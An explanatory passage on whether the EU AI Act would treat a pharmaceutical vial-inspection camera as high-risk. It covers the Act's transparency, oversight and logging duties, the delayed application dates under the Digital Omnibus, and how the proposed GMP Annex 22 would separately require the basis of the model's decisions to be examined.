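The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would probably not treat the vial camera as high-risk. One way a system can be high-risk is as a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs certification by an outside body. Those laws cover products such as lifts and medical devices, but not medicines. A model inside an infusion pump that checks the tube for air bubbles would normally count, because it is a safety component of a medical device. A factory camera that inspects finished pumps probably would not, because it is not part of the pump.

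A system can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as managing workers or the safety of water, gas and electricity supplies, with some exceptions. If the company used the vial camera's reject counts to rate individual workers on the filling line, the system could become high-risk even with no change to the camera or the network.

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that users can interpret its output and people can oversee and override it, and must explain its accuracy and limitations in the instructions. The system must also keep logs. The Act does not mention SHAP values or heat maps, or require a feature attribution for every verdict. For most Annex III uses, people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A worker with a poor rating might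 have this right, but it would not help a patient who received a cracked vial. Annex 22 would instead require the company to examine the basis for the network's decisions before using it, whether or not anyone asks.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems also start later than planned, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. At the June meeting, Commission staff agreed to work out what the amendment means for medicines regulation. If Annex 22 appears in early 2027, medicine makers will have the final text on explaining their inspection models well before either of the new dates.
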